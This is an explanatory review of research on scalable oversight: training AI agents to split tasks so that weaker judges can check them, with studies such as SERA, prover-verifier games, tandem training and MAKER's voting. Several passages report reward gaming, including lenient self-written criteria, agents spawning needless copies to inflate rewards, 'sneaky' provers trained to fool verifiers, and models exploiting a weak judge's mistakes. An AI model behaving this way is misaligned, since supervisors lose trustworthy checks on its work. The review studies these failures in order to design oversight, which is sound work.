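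The same model writes the criteria, does the work and scores it. If Lyu and colleagues had also rewarded the criteria for the model's success on the task, it could have learned to write lenient ones that its own work easily met. They instead train the writing of criteria separately. The software saves the state of the environment at the moment of delegation and has the model attempt the same subtask eight times. A program or an outside judge marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For every pair of one success and one failure, the criteria incur a penalty of

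$$\max(0,\ \delta - s_{\text{success}} + s_{\text{failure}})$$

where $s$ is the score under the criteria and $\delta$ is the margin by which a success should lead. If the criteria gave 0.65 to a success and 0.8 to a failure, with a margin of 0.1, the penalty would be 0.25. Training thus favours criteria that put real successes ahead of real failures. When all eight attempts get the same mark, there is nothing to compare and the software skips the group. If a judge wrongly passes every attempt at a subtask, the criteria for it never improve.

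A further reward is for the split itself. Call a copy that starts no copies of its own a leaf. Each decision to delegate earns

$$R \times \frac{\text{leaves below this delegation}}{\text{all leaves in the tree}}$$

where $R$ is the result of the original task. In the earlier tree, the leaves are A, B1 and B2. If the final list had been right, delegating to A would have earned 1/3 and delegating to B 2/3. With a wrong list, both earn nothing. The reward affects only the words with which the parent defines the subtask. Of every 20 training updates, 16 use the scores for the work, two use this reward and two train the criteria.

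### Where SERA's gains came from

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on TextCraft-Synth, with an additional extreme level, and on TextWorld-Sync, a cooking game in which several agents share one kitchen. In the kitchen, one agent may need a knife that another is using, and no program can check the subtasks separately, so a language model marked the attempts. SERA beat Gandhi and colleagues' method by 5.38 percentage points on the first benchmark and 13.14 on the second. Adding one part of the method at a time gives these success rates:

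| Reward for subtasks | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong (Gandhi and colleagues) | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Score under untrained criteria | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Score under trained criteria | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, plus credit for leaves | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Lyu and colleagues attribute the largest gains to training the criteria, which is true in the kitchen, where the training added 9 points. In the crafting game, more than half of the improvement came from the criteria before they were trained. Adding the credit for leaves slightly lowered the result in the crafting game, whose subtasks are largely independent. In the kitchen, it raised success on the extreme tasks from 5% to 23% but lowered success on the medium tasks from 93% to 85%. It made almost no difference on either benchmark when added to Gandhi and colleagues' method without the criteria.

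They also suggest that learning to judge subtasks makes the model better at solving them, because both skills share the same weights. Their evidence is mixed. When they trained the model to write criteria but kept the right-or-wrong rewards, its success rate rose to 72.5% in the crafting game and fell to 45.6% in the kitchen.

Another experiment shows how much depends on the outside marks. Lyu and colleagues added a reward for criteria that spread the scores of different attempts widely apart, on the theory that good criteria should separate better attempts from worse ones. Success in the crafting game fell to 65.8%, below the result with untrained criteria. Criteria can produce a wide spread and still score failed attempts highest, in which case the spread is no use. With the marks alone, the small model's own criteria worked slightly better as a training reward than having the much larger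 Kimi model write and apply them (74.8% against 73.1%), though the gap is not much larger than the variation between runs. SERA also needed about a quarter as many calls to the outside judge in the kitchen. All of these results come from one small model on two synthetic benchmarks.

Criteria written in advance would themselves be useful to a supervisor. The lawyer could read them before the work began and object that they do not mention parent companies. But SERA trains the criteria only to rank attempts at a subtask correctly. It does not check whether the criteria for separate subtasks together cover what the original task needs, or whether a person would understand them.

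### What each reward pays for

The 2025 proposal adds up the subtask rewards, Gandhi and colleagues average them, and SERA pays for a share of the leaves. The three formulas rank the same splits very differently. Suppose an agent produces a correct final list of contracts in one of three ways:

| Split | Sum | Average, with $\lambda = 0.4$ | Leaf credit per delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies read 50 contracts each, and three are right | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3 | 0.25 |
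| 200 copies read one contract each, and 198 are right | 1 + 198 = 199 | 1 + 0.4 × 0.99 = 1.396 | 0.005 |
| One copy counts the contracts correctly, and the root does the rest | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 | 1 |

The sum is highest for the 200 copies, which is also the split that suits the lawyer. But it would be almost twice as high if the agent started another 200 copies to confirm that each contract has a date. Gandhi and colleagues saw this behaviour when they based the bonus on the number of successful copies. The agent launched more and more copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and after about 40 training steps its success on the actual tasks collapsed.

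Averaging over subtasks means an agent no longer gains by simply creating more of them, and training stayed stable when averaging was used. But the third split has the highest average because its only subtask was very unlikely to fail, so an agent can still raise its bonus by delegating only easy subtasks.

Leaf credit is also highest for the third split. Lyu and colleagues intend trivial delegations to earn almost nothing, which holds when other copies do most of the work. But when the root does most of the work itself, the trivial copy is the only leaf, so its delegation gets full credit. Needless branching can also raise a delegation's credit. If the root splits the work between two copies and one of them divides its half among nine more, the credit for that half rises from 1/2 to 9/10 although the work is the same. Each of the nine extra delegations earns only 1/10, which discourages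 such branching.

There is no sign that the agents delegated uncontrollably. When Lyu and colleagues added leaf credit to the earlier method, a quarter of the training updates no longer needed the judge, but judge calls in the kitchen fell by 43%. Because the calls fell by more than a quarter, the agents were probably delegating less than before.

In all three formulas, only the reward for the whole task encourages the agent to choose subtasks that matter. This worked in the experiments because a program or a known answer could verify whether the whole task had succeeded, and because small models with limited context usually failed if they kept everything in the root. A stronger model could succeed with the third split, and then almost all the work would happen in a part of the tree that no subtask judge checks. None of the formulas gives a higher reward for subtasks that a weaker judge could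 easily check.

### Does recursion work beyond the training tasks?

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that every computable problem can be split recursively so that each call needs only a short context. For a computation of $T$ steps, each call has to hold the input plus a number of tokens proportional to $\log T$. For a million steps, $\log_2 T$ is about 20, so each call needs some multiple of 20 tokens beyond the input, whereas a single chain of thought would need something like a million. This requires that copies can start copies of their own to almost any depth. With a fixed limit on depth, a recursive model is no more powerful than one that periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary.

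This proof doesn't establish the first of the five premises, that hard tasks can be split into pieces within the judge's reach. Its splits follow the operation of a computer step by step, so a judge could face an astronomical number of pieces, none of which would mean much alone. Each call may also read the whole input, which the lawyer with 200 contracts can't do.

In the experiments, small models learned from worked examples of searches. One task was to decide which player wins from a given Go position on a 4×4 board. On positions that needed longer searches than any in training, the recursive model reproduced the whole search correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a chain-of-thought model. Another recursive model solved logic puzzles with 98% and 95% accuracy at the two difficulty levels it had trained on. At a harder level, its accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

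On Go positions like those in training, the chain-of-thought model gave the right result 96.9% of the time, but gave both the right result and a valid proof only 81.6% of the time. For the recursive model, the figures were 99.2% and 96.9%, so a supervisor who checked its steps would less often find a right answer with a faulty proof.

A follow-up paper, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), offers an explanation for the difference on longer tasks. The researchers trained small models to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. The chain-of-thought model saw the full record of the calculation, while the recursive model saw only the part it was working on. With enough data, both were almost perfect on new expressions of the same kind. When the record was 1.5 to 2 times as long as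 the longest in training, the recursive model was right 99.6% of the time and the chain-of-thought model 14.2%. When it was more than five times as long as the longest in training, the figures were 76.4% and 9.7%.

A model trained on the full record may learn a pattern that happens to predict the answer in training instead of learning the calculation. To test this, the researchers trained models on examples in which an inner result always equalled the final answer, then tested them on examples in which the two differed. The chain-of-thought model still copied the inner result in 92.7% of the tests and was right in 7.0%. The recursive model, which had no access to the inner result, was right in 87.3%.

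Yang and colleagues also prove that if a recursive model solves a subproblem correctly in training, it will solve it correctly inside any larger problem, because its input is the same. This guarantee does not cover new subproblems. In both papers, the training examples supplied the splits, so neither experiment tested whether a model can find a good split for an unfamiliar task.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) came closer to testing this in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, using language models that wrote their own splits. They trained the models by reinforcement learning on short tasks and tested them on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With recursion, scores on the long tasks rose roughly in step with scores on the short ones. Without recursion, the models improved much less on the long tasks than on the short ones. Recursive skills also carried over between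 subjects when the same kind of split worked for both, for example from matching documents by writing style to matching mathematics problems.

The gains from training on the short tasks carried over poorly to tasks that needed a different kind of split. On eight harder benchmarks, the training raised the average score of a recent 27-billion-parameter model only from 46.1 to 48.5. A weaker model improved from 15.3 to 22.3, about what it scored without recursion, and it learned to delegate less often. Gandhi and colleagues point to a similar limit in their own work, where most subtasks were smaller versions of the original task. Much real work divides into different kinds of job, such as searching, writing and testing.

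Zhang and colleagues got a larger improvement by having Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples from each benchmark, work out a suitable way to split the tasks, and build practice tasks that needed that split. After training on about 9,500 example runs, the 27-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5 and delegated in 97% of its runs instead of 43%. The model learned to apply splits that a stronger model had found, which is easier than finding them.

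The last experiment joined four tasks into a chain, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. The trained model completed 55.2% of the chains. A hint to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of itself lowered this to 47.2%, while training on examples of doing so raised it to 77.5%. The original model, which often failed the individual tasks, fell from 19.3% to 9.9% after training on the same examples.

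## Training for work that a weaker judge can follow

To reward work for being easy to check, a developer has to measure how well a weaker person or model can use it. Researchers have done this by timing people as they repair programs, having small models grade solutions, and having a weak model continue a strong model's reasoning from mid-sentence.

### One program, split in two ways

A car park is free for stays of up to 15 minutes. Longer stays cost $3 for every hour started, up to $20 a day. A program takes the lengths of all the stays on one day and adds up the charges.

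A split that suits a strong solver has two pieces. One builds a table of the charge for every possible stay, from 0 to 1,440 minutes, and the other looks up each stay and adds the charges. The program is fast because it works out each charge only once, and a good programmer can build the table with one line of code.

A split that suits a judge has four subtasks: deciding whether a stay is free, counting the hours that have started, working out what those hours cost under the daily limit, and finding the total. The judge can check each of the first three against one rule on the price list.

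Suppose the program rounds hours down, so a 100-minute stay costs $3 instead of $6. In the table version, the judge has to work through a line of code that applies all the rules at once. In the four-piece version, the piece that counts started hours returns 1 instead of 2 for 100 minutes, and anyone who runs it on that input will see the mistake. Both versions give the same total for any list of stays, so a final-answer reward scores them equally.

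### The area under a repair curve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, a separate study from their work on human ratings, proposed a score that does distinguish such splits. A model rewrites a program as several functions, each with a description of its subtask, and a person then tries to repair it. The *assistive value* of the split is the area under the curve of the program's quality against repair time:

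$$\eta(A_d) = \int_0^T \text{eval}(A_d^t)\, dt$$

Here $A_d$ is the split program, $A_d^t$ is the version the person has after $t$ minutes, and eval is the share of test cases it passes.

Suppose the car park program passes 40% of its tests at first, and the person has 30 minutes. With the four-piece version, the person gets it to 70% after 10 minutes and 100% after 15. With the table version, the person makes no progress for 20 minutes, then reaches 80% and gets no further.

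- Four pieces: $0.4 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 5 + 1 \times 15 = 22.5$
- Table: $0.4 \times 20 + 0.8 \times 10 = 16$

A program that nobody touched would score 12, so the repairs added 10.5 with one split and 4 with the other.

The score gives more weight to early progress, which is not always what a supervisor needs. A third version that left the person stuck at 40% for 25 minutes and then led to a complete repair would score only 15. The table version scores higher, even though it still fails a fifth of its tests at the end.

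### Critique, refine, rank

To learn what helps people, Wen and colleagues had several models split the same programs in different ways. Programmers repaired the results and then wrote down how each split had helped or hindered them. The researchers looked for pairs of splits with very different assistive values and comments that explained the difference. They needed only five pairs, which they put into the prompts of a language model, GPT-4, as examples. The model then improves a new split in three stages:

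1. *Critique.* It reads a first attempt at a split and predicts what a programmer would find unhelpful.
2. *Refine.* It rewrites the split to deal with the criticism.
3. *Rank.* It compares the candidates in pairs and picks the one it expects to have the highest assistive value.

One example is code for a game in which two players empty chests of coins. The criticism is that the split follows the code's syntax instead of the main steps of the argument, with separate functions for setting up the list of chests and making a move. Programmers preferred a version in which one function contained the conditions under which the game can never end. They could quickly see that this part was correct and that the error was elsewhere.

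An automated check compared each program's outputs before and after splitting, and rejected any split that changed them. The splits therefore did not fix or break the programs, at least on the test cases, and any improvement came from the person.

### Thirty programmers and 177 hours

The study involved 30 Python programmers, mostly students. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international olympiads. The other 19 could solve problems of medium difficulty but rarely hard ones. They worked for 177 hours in total on 30 competition problems for which GPT-4 had written a faulty program.

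| Programs repaired completely | Without a split | With the learned split |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

With the splits, experts and non-experts each repaired ten more of the 30 programs, and non-experts with the splits did slightly better than experts without them. The splits also cut the time non-experts took to reach an average of 68% of tests passed from 40 minutes to 12. They made little difference on easy problems.

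The simple rule of moving every loop and if-statement into its own function did not work nearly as well. It produced the most pieces and the simplest ones, but they did not help people much.

People were also poor at telling which splits would help. Wen and colleagues showed programmers pairs of splits and asked which would make repair easier, without having them do the repairs. The majority vote of three programmers was right 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4 was right 66.7% of the time without examples and 78.1% with them. Training a decomposer on people's opinions of its splits might therefore teach it nothing useful. In the contract review, the developer would instead need the lawyer to review contracts under each split, then count the errors the lawyer found.

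### When a model does the checking

The splits also helped models judge whether a program was correct. On problems from the APPS collection, GPT-4's accuracy on its own programs rose from 10.2% to 42.9%, and the weaker GPT-3.5's accuracy on GPT-4's programs rose from 6.1% to 22.4%. These gains are large, but both models still did worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. On a second collection, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 26.7% to 62.5%.

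Models gained less from a split when they had to repair the programs. On APPS, after GPT-4 tried to fix its programs, 18.3% passed every test without a split and 21.7% passed with one. On the second collection, a split raised the share from 6.3% to 12.5%.

### Does the study support the 2025 proposal?

This study supports the claim that a model can learn from records of people's work which ways of splitting a task will help them, and can predict this better than they can. Mai and colleagues cite it as evidence for a stronger claim, that reasoning models can learn to split tasks into subtasks that a human-level model can solve.

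The model in the study reorganised finished programs, whereas the decomposer in the Bonn proposal has to divide the contract review before anyone has read a contract. The study's model learned from five pairs of examples in its prompt, and its weights did not change. The researchers trained a smaller model, Code-LLaMA, to imitate the resulting splits, but they tested the splits only with the ranking model and with models as judges. They suggest reinforcement learning as a next step. The ranking model is wrong about more than a fifth of pairs. If it provided the reward, the model being trained could learn to exploit the ranking model's mistakes, as happened with the weak judge in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

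The programmers could submit their code at any time and see its test score, so they did not have to decide for themselves whether it was right. A supervisor would often lack that help. Wen and colleagues also did not test the method on subtle errors that people tend to overlook. The strongest model in the study was GPT-4. Today's models fail on much harder problems, and their errors may be of a different kind.

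### Solutions that a small model can check

A developer can also leave the task whole and train the model to write solutions that are easier to check. In the OpenAI study *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) called this property *legibility*. They first trained a model only to get the final answers right on grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became hard to understand. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

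The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. In each round, the verifier first learns to score right solutions higher than wrong ones. The prover then trains to write solutions that the verifier accepts, which should be correct when it plays the helpful role and wrong when it plays the sneaky role. The next verifier trains on solutions from all the rounds so far, so it learns from the errors that fooled earlier verifiers.

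The reward depends on how far a solution's score is above the average for the same problem and role. For a score 0.8 above the average, the prover receives:

| Role | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sneaky | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Any solution that scores at or below the average receives −1. The helpful prover therefore gains nothing from convincing text alone, because the penalty for a convincing wrong answer is as large as the reward for a convincing right one.

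Ideally, the verifier would accept every solution from the helpful prover and reject every wrong solution from any prover. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium with these properties under idealised assumptions, which real neural networks do not meet. In practice, the verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds, and people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy for people to judge as those of the model before training, and many more of them were correct. People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

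The method worked when the verifier's original training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training with the method became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Although the researchers may not have found the best settings for these sizes, a useful judge may need to be weaker than the model it checks, but not by too much.

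### The price of legibility

The helpful prover was about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correct answers, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee ran a similar game with small open models and found a larger loss, with 57.0% accuracy from training on answers alone and 22.3% from the game. They think part of the gap may arise because the prover could not reason privately before writing its solution.

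Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by separating solving from explaining, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. One model learns to solve the problems. A second, the translator, learns to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. Accuracy with the translator was 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's. Kim and Lee observed that the rewritten solutions were mostly shorter and better organised, but they did not ask people to judge them, so it is unclear how much easier the solutions are to check.

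The programming study also split programs after a model had written them. When Wen and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 to write its programs in separate functions from the start, the average share of tests passed fell from 41.5% to 37.4%. The number of fully correct programs fell only from 22 to 20 of 120, so the evidence that this kind of training or prompting lowers accuracy is weaker for programming than for mathematics.

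A translated solution does not necessarily describe how the solver found its answer. As with a chain of thought, this matters when the steps support a conclusion without proving it. In Kim and Lee's experiment, about 43% of the solver's answers were wrong, and the translator was meant to preserve those too. The reward penalised translations that made a wrong answer look unusually convincing, but applying this penalty required knowing the right answers. Kirchner and colleagues needed known answers for the same reason, and they leave open whether legible writing carries over to subjects without them.

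### Taking turns with a weaker model

West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, count a solution as intelligible to a weaker model if that model can take over at random points without spoiling the result. This means they don't have to define legibility in advance. During training, a strong model (the *senior*) and a weaker one that does not learn (the *junior*) write each solution together. A coin toss determines which model writes each word. If the final answer is right, training makes the senior more likely to write that way again. A private shorthand that the junior cannot continue tends to lead to wrong answers, so the senior stops using it.

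The senior in their main experiment was a version of Llama 2 that had learned to put calculations in double angle brackets when it was trained on grade-school mathematics. The junior did not use this notation. Within 20 training updates, the share of the senior's solutions that contained it fell from 99% to 0%. When the same senior trained without a junior, the share stayed at 99%. When the junior wrote in German, French, Serbian or Bulgarian, the senior also switched from English to the junior's language.

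The senior's accuracy fell from 39% to 33% over those 20 updates and kept falling after that, though it stayed mostly above the junior's 24%. Tandem training may not be the cause, because accuracy also fell when the senior trained alone. The simple training method ignored failed attempts and so gradually favoured easy problems. Correcting this removed most of the drop in accuracy.

Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied the same idea to a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on competition mathematics. The junior was a frozen copy of the senior, made before training. They tested each trained senior alone, then alternating with the junior after each reasoning step. A problem counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was right.

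| Training | Senior alone | Senior and junior in turns | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

Tandem training barely reduced accuracy here. When the models took turns, its advantage was only about as large as the margin of error on each figure, but it appeared on all four sets of problems. The obvious alternative, a penalty for departing from the junior's style, did worse. A weak penalty had no effect, and a strong one lowered the senior's own score to 50.2%.

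For training, the researchers kept the coin toss at every word because a senior could exploit longer turns. If control changed only at the end of a sentence, the senior could stay in control by never ending its sentence.

Tandem training does not produce subtasks, but the decomposer in the Bonn proposal has a similar incentive, because it loses its final reward if the weaker model cannot complete the subtasks. Jiao and colleagues warn, however, that a successful handoff does not prove the junior understands the senior's reasoning. The senior may correct the junior's mistakes, or the junior may work out some of the answer on its own.

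### Continuing the work and checking it

A judge has to find errors in a solution, and a model that can continue the solution may still be unable to find them. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, examined how closely the two abilities are related. They collected about 84,000 chains of reasoning from 12 open models, cut them off at various points and had two small models continue from there. A chain scored well if the small models often reached the right answer.

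Chains from more accurate models tended to be less useful to the small models, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but ranked second to last in usefulness. But Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first and third in usefulness.

The researchers then asked small models to judge whether whole chains were correct, including chains in which another model had planted an error. The results depended on the subject:

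- In mathematics, chains that were easier to continue were also easier to judge. The small models raised fewer false alarms and caught more errors.
- On logic puzzles from law school admission tests, they raised fewer false alarms but did not catch more errors.
- On graduate-level science questions, the link disappeared once the researchers allowed for the length of the chains.

Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a small model can recheck a calculation it is shown but cannot supply scientific facts it never learned. Tandem training might therefore make mathematical work easier to check but do little for work that depends on expert knowledge. Their evidence is only correlational, and none of the judges were people. They also found that three reward models, which developers use to score answers in training, scored legible chains barely higher than illegible ones, so ordinary training with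 such models would not encourage legibility.

### Splitting the instructions

A model can also do its task well and still deliver something the user did not want. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi et al., 2026) addresses this by breaking the question of what the user wants into smaller questions before the work begins. Someone who asks for a recipe-sharing website may have views on dozens of details without knowing how to state them. The model draws up a tree of topics and asks short questions about each one. The user chooses or ranks options, or replies "don't care" or "don't know". After each topic, the model records the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree. Finally, it writes a requirements document for the website.

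The tests used 37 documents based on real websites. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, played a non-expert user who wanted what each document described, and a judge model counted how many of the requirements appeared in the result.

| Model that wrote the document | No questions | Open conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
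| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The headline gain of 54% is for Gemini and compares the tree with an open conversation, which had done worse than asking no questions. Compared with asking no questions, the tree's gain was 19% for Gemini and under 4% for Claude. A real non-expert tried the system on only ten cases, and in those cases too the document improved as the person answered more questions.

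Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. Its reward was minus the share of "don't care" replies, so three such replies out of twelve earned −0.25. This reward depends only on the user's reactions, while most rewards in this field require a known answer. The overall score rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536, but the average on the three parts of the document left out of training fell from 0.500 to 0.487. With GPT-5 in the supporting roles, that average rose a little. Adding a reward based on the intended requirements raised the overall score to 0.559. A model could avoid "don't care" replies by asking only about things that matter to everyone, and would then miss the unusual wishes the questions are meant to find.

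The method addresses the requirements but does not check the finished code. In the contract review, it could establish early whether two suppliers with the same parent company count as one, so the decomposer would include ownership in the subtasks. The model would have to identify this as a question worth asking, without relying on the lawyer to think of it.

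## How small a subtask has to be

*Granularity* is the amount of work each subtask contains. A subtask is small enough for a solver if the solver gets it right more often than wrong, because repeated attempts will then tend to agree on the right answer. It is small enough for a judge if the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. The two conditions often come apart, even within the contract review:

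| Subtask | Is the solver usually right? | Can the lawyer tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Does clause 14 commit the company to more than $1 million a year? | Yes | Yes |
| Does any clause in this 900-page contract do so? (It doesn't.) | Yes | Only by reading 900 pages |
| Which two of the 200 contracts name the same bank account? | Perhaps not | Yes, by comparing two numbers |
| Which of two suppliers will still be a good partner in ten years? | No | No |

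If a clause in the 900-page contract did break the limit, the solver could cite it and the lawyer would only have to read that clause. The same question can therefore be small enough to judge if the answer is yes but far too large if the answer is no, and the decomposer has to write the question before anyone knows which it is.

Suppose a solver is right 90% of the time and the judge approves 95% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. Only 90% of the approved answers are right, so the approval adds no information, and it wouldn't with a more skilled solver either. Now suppose the solver is right only 10% of the time, but the judge approves 95% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. About 91% of the approved answers are right, so a good judge can make up for a weak solver, though each approval takes roughly ten attempts.

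### Voting on single steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) addresses only the solver's condition. Its system, MAKER, splits a task into single steps and has copies of a small language model answer each one. Instead of using a judge, the copies vote until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other.

Let $p$ be the chance that a single vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The original contains $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. This is true of every such sequence, so the chances of the two outcomes have the same ratio. If $r = (1-p)/p$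 is the average number of wrong votes for each right one, then

$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + r^k}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and a lead of 2, the right answer wins 81 times for every time the wrong one does, or 98.8% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all $s$ of them right is

$$P(\text{no mistakes}) = \left(1 + r^k\right)^{-s}$$

For 1,048,575 steps at 99.9% accuracy per vote, this gives:

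| Lead | Chance of a mistake at one step | Chance of a flawless run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a thousand | Practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 3.0 |

Raising the required lead from 2 votes to 3 takes 50% more votes and turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

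Less accurate solvers need more votes per step. For a 95% chance of completing a run of the same length without errors, a solver with 99% accuracy needs a lead of 4, which takes about 4 votes per step. At 90% accuracy it needs a lead of 8 and 10 votes, and at 60% it needs a lead of 42 and about 210 votes. At 50% or below, no lead is enough against a single wrong answer.

### What larger pieces cost

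Suppose each subtask contains $m$ steps instead of one, and two votes agree only if all $m$ steps match. A copy gets the whole sequence right with probability $p^m$. A rival answer with one particular mistake has probability $(1-p)p^{m-1}$. The ratio between them is the same as before, so voting can still find the right answer. But the two together account for only $p^{m-1}$ of all attempts. The rest match neither and are wasted. If one step costs $c$, the whole task costs about

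$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{p^{m-1}(2p-1)}$$

The cost grows exponentially with $m$. For the same lead, and compared with single steps, it is:

| Steps per subtask | At 99.9% accuracy per step | At 99% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 times | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 1.1 times | 2.7 times |
| 1,000 | 2.7 times | 23,000 times |
| 10,000 | 22,000 times | More than $10^{43}$ times |

The cost increases only modestly until a subtask is about as long as the solver's average run between mistakes, which is 1,000 steps at 99.9% accuracy per step and 100 steps at 99%. Beyond that length, it rises steeply. The formula therefore gives a reason to avoid very large subtasks, but little reason to prefer single steps to subtasks of ten steps.

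The formula favours larger pieces because of two simplifications. It counts only one wrong answer per subtask, although a mistake could occur at any of the $m$ steps, and it holds accuracy constant throughout. Meyerson and colleagues argue that a model becomes less reliable as the text of its earlier steps builds up, which would make short pieces more accurate, in addition to needing less computation to repeat.

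A solver that makes a tenth as many mistakes can take subtasks about ten times as long for the same money. But the lawyer judging the work still can't read ten times as many pages, so with a strong solver, the judge limits the size of the subtasks.

### Twenty disks

The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes $2^D - 1$ moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In an earlier study that Meyerson and colleagues cite, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks grew.

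Each call to the model contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and the software passed both to the next call.

The researchers first measured several models' error rates on a sample of steps. The rates hardly changed as the number of disks grew, and small models without long reasoning did about as well as more advanced ones. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini, which made more mistakes than the reasoning model o3-mini but had a much lower projected cost, and set the lead at 3. The full run contained no mistakes.

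Nearly all the steps were settled within a few votes, but step 10,241 took 18. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. Some copies mistook the first disk on one list, number 14, for the top disk, which was number 2, and concluded that disk 13 could go there. The wrong votes were split between two answers that made this same illegal move but wrote the resulting position differently. If the software had compared only the moves, the wrong votes would have counted together and the vote would have been closer.

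A high average accuracy doesn't protect a run from a step like this, because one such step is enough to ruin a million-step run. If only 40% of votes on a step are right and the other 60% agree on a wrong answer, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of 3 votes, and under 2% of the time when it needs a lead of 10. Taking more votes to reach a larger lead therefore makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

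MAKER reduces the danger by rejecting any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both are signs of confused reasoning. It then asks the model for another. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. In one kind of rejected answer, the model misread the position, kept repeating its reasoning ("Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think") and ran out of space.

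Discarding long answers changed the average little because they were rare. It mainly affected steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been one or two such steps in the entire run. There were many more when the software allowed long answers and repaired faulty formatting, and discarding suspect answers removed some of them. When each answer covers a single step, discarding one wastes very little work. Length and faulty formatting may be less useful as warning signs in a model that training has penalised for them, since it could learn to write short, well-formatted wrong answers.

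### What was settled before the run

The researchers supplied the steps and the strategy in advance, so the run tested only whether a model can carry out a plan. They acknowledge this and call finding good decompositions a separate open question. They also knew the right move at every step, which let them measure $p$ and choose the lead before the full run. On a task that nobody can check, a developer would have to estimate $p$ some other way.

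Votes also had to match exactly. Disk positions are easy to match, but in a question about a contract, "$1.2 million a year" and "an annual commitment of $1,200,000" would count as different answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model decide which answers are equivalent, which brings back a judge that can make mistakes.

In a preliminary experiment, the system chose its own splits for multiplication problems. Some copies proposed ways to divide a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Multiplication has well-known decompositions, so finding a split for an unfamiliar task would be much harder.

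Voting can't replace the trusted judge either, because it measures whether copies of one model agree, and they may all misread a two-year total as a yearly sum. A person could easily judge each move in the Hanoi run, but checking them all at ten seconds a move would take about 2,900 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work.

The same formula does apply to judges. If several lawyers, each right 99% of the time, read each contract until one verdict leads by two votes, the chance of getting all 200 right rises from 13% to 98%, with an average of about two readings per contract. This assumes the lawyers' mistakes are independent. But the judges in Ought's film experiment mostly went wrong by overlooking missing evidence, and more judges who read the same way would probably overlook it too.

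### Long tasks that a single model can finish

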